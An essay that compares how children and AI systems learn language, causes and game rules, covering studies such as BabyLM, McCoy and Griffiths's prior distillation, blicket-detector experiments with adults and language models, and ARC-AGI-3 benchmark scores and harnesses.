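Other researchers have trained a network on what a child sees as well as hears. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child* (2024), Vong, Wang, Orhan and Lake used 61 hours of video from a camera that a child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The network learned to associate what was in view with what people were saying. It picked the right picture for a word from a set of four about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It learned this from a tiny fraction of one child's experience, with no built-in knowledge of language. But it received the speech as typed transcripts, so people had already identified the words in the sound.

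*Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (McCoy and Griffiths, 2025) comes closest to the "perfect marriage" in Gopnik's heading. McCoy and Griffiths started with a Bayesian model whose prior favours some languages over others. They drew many artificial languages from that prior and trained a neural network to learn each one from a few examples. This training gave the network starting connections that favoured the same kinds of language as the Bayesian model. The network could then learn new artificial patterns from little data, as the Bayesian model could. It also learned parts of English grammar from millions of words of real speech to children, which was more data than the Bayesian model could handle.

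This method combines the strengths that Gopnik listed, but it keeps the main weakness of top-down learning, because McCoy and Griffiths had to choose the prior. It moves knowledge from a Bayesian model into a network without explaining how a child comes to have that knowledge.

### Is the comparison fair?

A common reply is that counting only words makes children look more efficient than they are. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had about 13,000 hours of sights and sounds by age three, along with the attention of adults who point at things and respond. The child also has a brain shaped by evolution, while a network starts with random connections. On this view, pretraining stands in for both evolution and infancy, so the fair comparison is between a child learning a new word and a trained model using examples in its prompt. The difference in the number of examples they need is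 then small.

The part about sights and sounds is plausible but hard to demonstrate. Children born blind learn to talk too, so vision can't be essential. Adding pictures has done little for BabyLM entries, and the only new model in the 2025 contest's image track did worse than the older models the organisers supplied for comparison. The contest's rules may partly explain this, since entrants had to use ready-made numerical descriptions of the images and could not train the visual part themselves.

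Evolution is a better explanation, but it supports Gopnik's argument more than it rebuts it. Evolution could have given children useful expectations about what words and causes are like, which would amount to a prior, though it can't have given them the word "ibex" or any fact about spam. If that prior is why children need less data, machines lack something that children have, and Gopnik's advice to study children still makes sense. The BabyLM results don't settle how much of that prior is specific to language. As Bazin and colleagues point out, the failure of current models doesn't prove that children need an inborn grammar.

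The comparison is also unfair to machines, because models trained on trillions of words learn law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, which no three-year-old knows. BabyLM models learn much of what they know about grammar from the first 10 million words. Comparing the trillions of words used to train a large model with the millions a child hears therefore exaggerates how much text a network needs to match a child's grammar, although no BabyLM entry has consistently matched it even with 100 million words.

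### Tasks that are easy for a five-year-old

Gopnik also wrote that problems easy for a five-year-old were "still extremely perplexing to computers" and much harder than learning chess. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues tested something close to this in *Humanity's First Exam*. They wrote 544 questions that most people should find easy, in groups of four closely related ones, and gave them to 18 models. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them.

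The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and related questions, the average fell to 86 per cent. Some drop is inevitable, because a model that is right 97 per cent of the time would get four unrelated questions all right only 89 per cent of the time. But people expect a right answer the first time they ask how many mugs are steaming, and Kelly and colleagues contrast such errors with AI's progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics.

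The questions were deliberately chosen to be hard for models. Each group was based on a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, and that reviewers thought it absurd for a leading model to fail. So the scores probably understate how well the best models do on easy questions in general. The exam also doesn't compare models with children. One of its questions asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, which many five-year-olds couldn't answer because they can't yet read.

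Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short image questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses. Gopnik's sentence is now far too strong for questions that a computer can answer in words. It remains partly true of reporting what is in a picture, which is odd because recognising images was the great success of deep learning when she wrote.

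## Do large models learn causes and explore as children do?

Gopnik hardly discussed active exploration in the 2017 article, but by 2019 it was one of her main arguments. In her chapter of *Possible Minds*, she wrote that children are active learners, while AI systems passively take in data. She suggested giving machines curiosity and letting them act on the world. In a Wall Street Journal column that October, she listed exploration, model-building and social learning as things AI could copy from babies.

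In *Transmission versus truth, imitation versus innovation* (2023), Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik argued that large language models pass on what people already know, whereas children explore to find out what is true. For example, they asked people and models whether to use a ruler, a teapot or a stove to draw a circle without a compass. A ruler is usually found with a compass, but only the teapot has a round base to trace. The models were about as good as people at saying which objects belong together, but worse at finding new uses for them. The models tested were from GPT-4's generation or earlier, so the result is dated.

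### Seeking control

In late 2025 Yiu and colleagues still wrote that language models have "very limited causal inference and learning capacities". They say a model can learn that the words "fire" and "smoke" go together without any idea that fire causes smoke. They attribute any causal reasoning it does show to patterns in text written by people who do have such ideas. The studies they cite for these limits date from 2021 to 2024 and predate the models that do best on the tests described below.

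Their positive proposal is that children look for empowerment (varied actions with predictable effects), an idea that Daniel Polani and colleagues developed to explain how intelligence might emerge in very simple organisms. The measure is the mutual information between actions A and outcomes O:

I(A; O) = H(O) − H(O | A)

H(O) is the uncertainty about the outcome, in bits, before we know which action the learner took. H(O | A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The difference is large only if outcomes vary and the actions explain the variation.

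Rewarding empowerment therefore differs from rewarding novelty. Engineers have tried rewarding programs for finding new information, but such a program can get stuck in front of a television showing static, which is always new. Empowerment avoids this problem because nothing the program does changes the static in a predictable way. Rewarding empowerment also differs from ordinary reinforcement learning because the outcome doesn't have to be valuable to the learner.

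Babies seem to enjoy control for its own sake. In experiments in the 1970s, Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a crib mobile to a baby's foot, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months varied their kicks and watched the effect. In studies like this, babies kept kicking after they had mostly stopped looking at the mobile, except for a quick glance to check that it had moved. This suggests that they weren't kicking only to see it move.

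Toddlers also learn more from actions than from coincidences. If a two-year-old sees a hand push a toy car into a block and a light come on, the child will push the car into the block to get the light. If the car moves into the block by itself, the child looks towards the light in expectation but doesn't push the car to produce it, which children generally don't do until about four. A language model's training runs in the opposite order, starting with an enormous record of what people did and saw.

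To test the proposal directly, Yiu and colleagues invented three machines that turn one star into another. Each had a large, a medium and a small slot. On the first machine, the slot determined the size of the new star. On the second, every slot gave the same size, and on the third, the size was random. If a player uses the three slots equally often, the first machine provides log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits of empowerment. The other two provide none, because the player can't control the star's size by choosing a slot.

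Eighty children aged five to ten and 120 adults watched the machines produce 27 stars and then had to make new things. Each machine now had an extra-small slot. When asked for an extra-small star, 46 per cent of the children and 81 per cent of the adults chose that slot on the first machine, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. Many of them also applied what they had learned to hats and to the brightness of light bulbs. When Yiu and colleagues asked which machine they would keep for work, 49 per cent of the children and 75 per cent of the adults chose the first.

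In a second study, 66 children and 60 adults inserted the stars themselves. On one machine the slot controlled size while brightness varied at random, and on the other the slot controlled brightness while size varied at random. When asked which machine they would keep, 73 per cent of the children chose the size machine to make things bigger, and 71 per cent chose the brightness machine to make things brighter.

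So children can recognise controllable variety and use it when they need something in particular. It is less clear from these studies whether they seek it out, because anyone who has to make a small hat has a practical reason to avoid a random machine. Yiu and colleagues came closest to testing free exploration when they asked people which machine they would keep to play with. The children split almost evenly among the three machines, while 59 per cent of the adults still chose the first. The studies also included no AI systems, so they don't show that such systems lack this preference or would learn better with it.

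### Blickets for adults and models

GX-Chen and colleagues also tested language models on the blicket detector, the machine that lights up for certain objects. In *Language agents mirror human causal reasoning biases* (2025), they reported that models reliably found the OR rule, where any one blicket is enough, but struggled with the AND rule, even when the evidence for it was just as good. The bias appeared across model families and sizes, and made the models answer more like adults than like children. The researchers suggested that models might have inherited the bias from human text. They reduced it by having the model generate hypotheses and then eliminate those that didn't fit.

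*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, 2026) then compared models with adults who chose their own tests. Of the 306 adults recruited, 102 could try any combination of four objects on a machine and stop when they liked. Two of the objects were called "nexioms", a new word meant to keep people from relying on what they knew about blickets. The participants then had to say which objects were nexioms and choose between the two rules. Six language models did the same task, with 24 trials for each rule.

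| Learner | Fully right, AND rule | Fully right, OR rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 | 19 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

Samiei and colleagues stress that even strong models generally fell short of the "top human" participants under the AND rule. But they defined top humans as people with perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, with 92 per cent fully right compared with 67 per cent. However, the 24 trials are weaker evidence than results from 24 different people, because they were six arrangements of nexioms repeated four times with the randomness setting at zero. The other five models did worse than the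 adults under the AND rule, which fits the bias that GX-Chen and colleagues found.

The experiment included no children, so it can't show whether GPT-5 explores a blicket machine better or worse than a four-year-old. This is a serious gap, because preschoolers had outperformed undergraduates on the AND rule in the earlier study by Lucas and colleagues.

The other 204 adults show how much it matters to see the results of one's own tests. Half watched an active participant's tests. The other half proposed their own tests but saw the results of an active participant's tests instead. Under the AND rule, 69 per cent of the active group identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of the watchers and 12 per cent of the proposers. The active group's advantage evidently didn't come merely from thinking up experiments. But the proposers scored so low that the mismatch between their tests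 and the results may have confused them.

### How much a test can tell

A calculation shows why the AND rule is harder. Suppose a learner knows that exactly two of four objects, A, B, C and D, are causal, but not which two or which rule applies. Six possible pairs and two rules make 12 equally likely hypotheses. A test that reduces N hypotheses to M provides log₂(N ÷ M) bits of information.

If the learner tests A alone, the machine lights only if the rule is OR and A is one of the two causal objects. Three hypotheses fit that result, and the other nine fit a dark machine. The average gain is

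¼ × log₂(12 ÷ 3) + ¾ × log₂(12 ÷ 9) ≈ 0.81 bits

If the learner tests A and B together, the machine lights under five of the six OR hypotheses (all except C and D) and one of the six AND hypotheses (A and B). Either result leaves six hypotheses, so the test gives exactly 1 bit of information, the most any test with two outcomes can give on average. Testing all four objects at once gives no information, because the machine would light under every hypothesis.

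A learner who expects the OR rule might test the objects one at a time. If the rule is actually AND, the machine stays dark for A, B and C, leaving nine, then seven, then six hypotheses. Together, the three tests provide 1 bit of information, as much as a single test of a pair. The learner has ruled out OR but still knows nothing about which pair is causal, and testing D alone would add nothing.

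A learner who chooses the best tests in this example never needs more than four. Samiei and colleagues worked with 32 hypotheses instead of 12, because they allowed any number of objects to be nexioms, so their participants had more to rule out. Adults who got the AND rule fully right used 11.2 tests on average, and GPT-5 used 10.4. The average for all active adults was 9.6, which implies that those who failed stopped after about six. Stopping too early may explain at least some of the adults' trouble with the AND rule.

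### Games without instructions

A blicket machine offers very little to explore, and a language model may have read dozens of papers about it. ARC-AGI-3 is a broader test of exploration, made by the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests that are easy for people and hard for AI. It consists of turn-based games with no instructions. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the player receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning.

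The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the player used:

score = (human baseline actions ÷ player's actions)², up to a maximum of 100 per cent

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The baseline, which comes from people playing a game for the first time, is demanding. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 per cent.

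When the test came out in March 2026, models could barely play. The launch post, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, put the best AI at 0.26 per cent, while Zeng and colleagues give 0.51 per cent for the same month. Newer models did no better that spring. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September, or 99.9 per cent with a different setup.

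| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, spring 2026 | 0.4% | not given |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.8% | 38.3%, on the public games only |
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |

The scores for the last three models come from ARC Prize's results table and from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, a news report on the results the foundation released on 4 December. The table's 97.7 per cent for Fable 5.2 appears to be an adapter score, because the table's figures for the other two models match the adapter scores that Faisal reports. ARC Prize also runs a competition whose winning programs must be open source and able to run offline. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

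### What the setup adds

The two columns differ mainly in what the model can remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, it lost the oldest moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, while it produced about a sixth as much output.

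According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any company's special settings keeps comparisons fair. That is a good reason to use the setup for ranking models from different companies, but not for comparing a model with a child, because the model forgets its whole plan after each move and a child doesn't.

The gap has also led to misleading comparisons. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although only Astra had the adapter. (A harness is the software around a model, including its tools and memory.) Constantin also notes that Astra with the adapter scored 96.7 per cent even when its reasoning effort was set to none, far above its best score in the standard setup.

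Still, the headline overstates the harness's contribution. The adapter contains no knowledge of the games and gives the model back its own earlier work. With similar help, Sol scored only 38.3 per cent, on public games that were apparently easier for it than the others. Even without the adapter, the best score rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent in about two months.

But a harness can do much more than preserve memory. Zeng and colleagues built one that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, and plan with it. Using Claude Opus 4.8, and rerunning the games with weaker scores with Claude Fable 5, they reached 99 per cent on the public games in July. People had built a large part of the scientific method into that harness. By September Astra was doing something similar without such a harness. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on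 ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra represented the games' mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track them. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels.

### Exploring to win and exploring to learn

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that language models have very limited causal learning. A player learns causes by intervention when it tries actions in an unfamiliar game, works out the rules from the effects and uses them to win. Like new proofs, the games fit poorly with Gopnik's library comparison, because ARC Prize's designers invented the rules and kept them from the public. The models may have learned their general methods of experimenting from human text, but people also learn much of their scientific method from others.

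Gopnik's claim about children is broader than what ARC-AGI-3 tests. The human baseline doesn't come from five-year-olds, many of whom might play the games badly. The games also have a short list of legal actions and a tidy grid, while a two-year-old in a kitchen has to find out what actions are possible. What a model learns in a game stays in its notes and stored reasoning. Its connections don't change, so it will have to learn the same game again next time unless someone saves that record.

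Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on the test, told Push to Talk in *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that beating it wouldn't mean AI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI). ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. According to Faisal, the foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, for early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Those tasks would be closer to Augie's theorizing about vegetables than anything in the current games.

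Children also explore for reasons that don't help in ARC-AGI-3. It rewards players for finding the goal and reaching it in as few actions as possible, so any experiment that doesn't help them win lowers their score. A child who pressed the same button 20 times to see whether it always worked would do very badly. Yiu and colleagues describe children who try things whether or not the result is worth anything, and who may find a use for what they learn much later.
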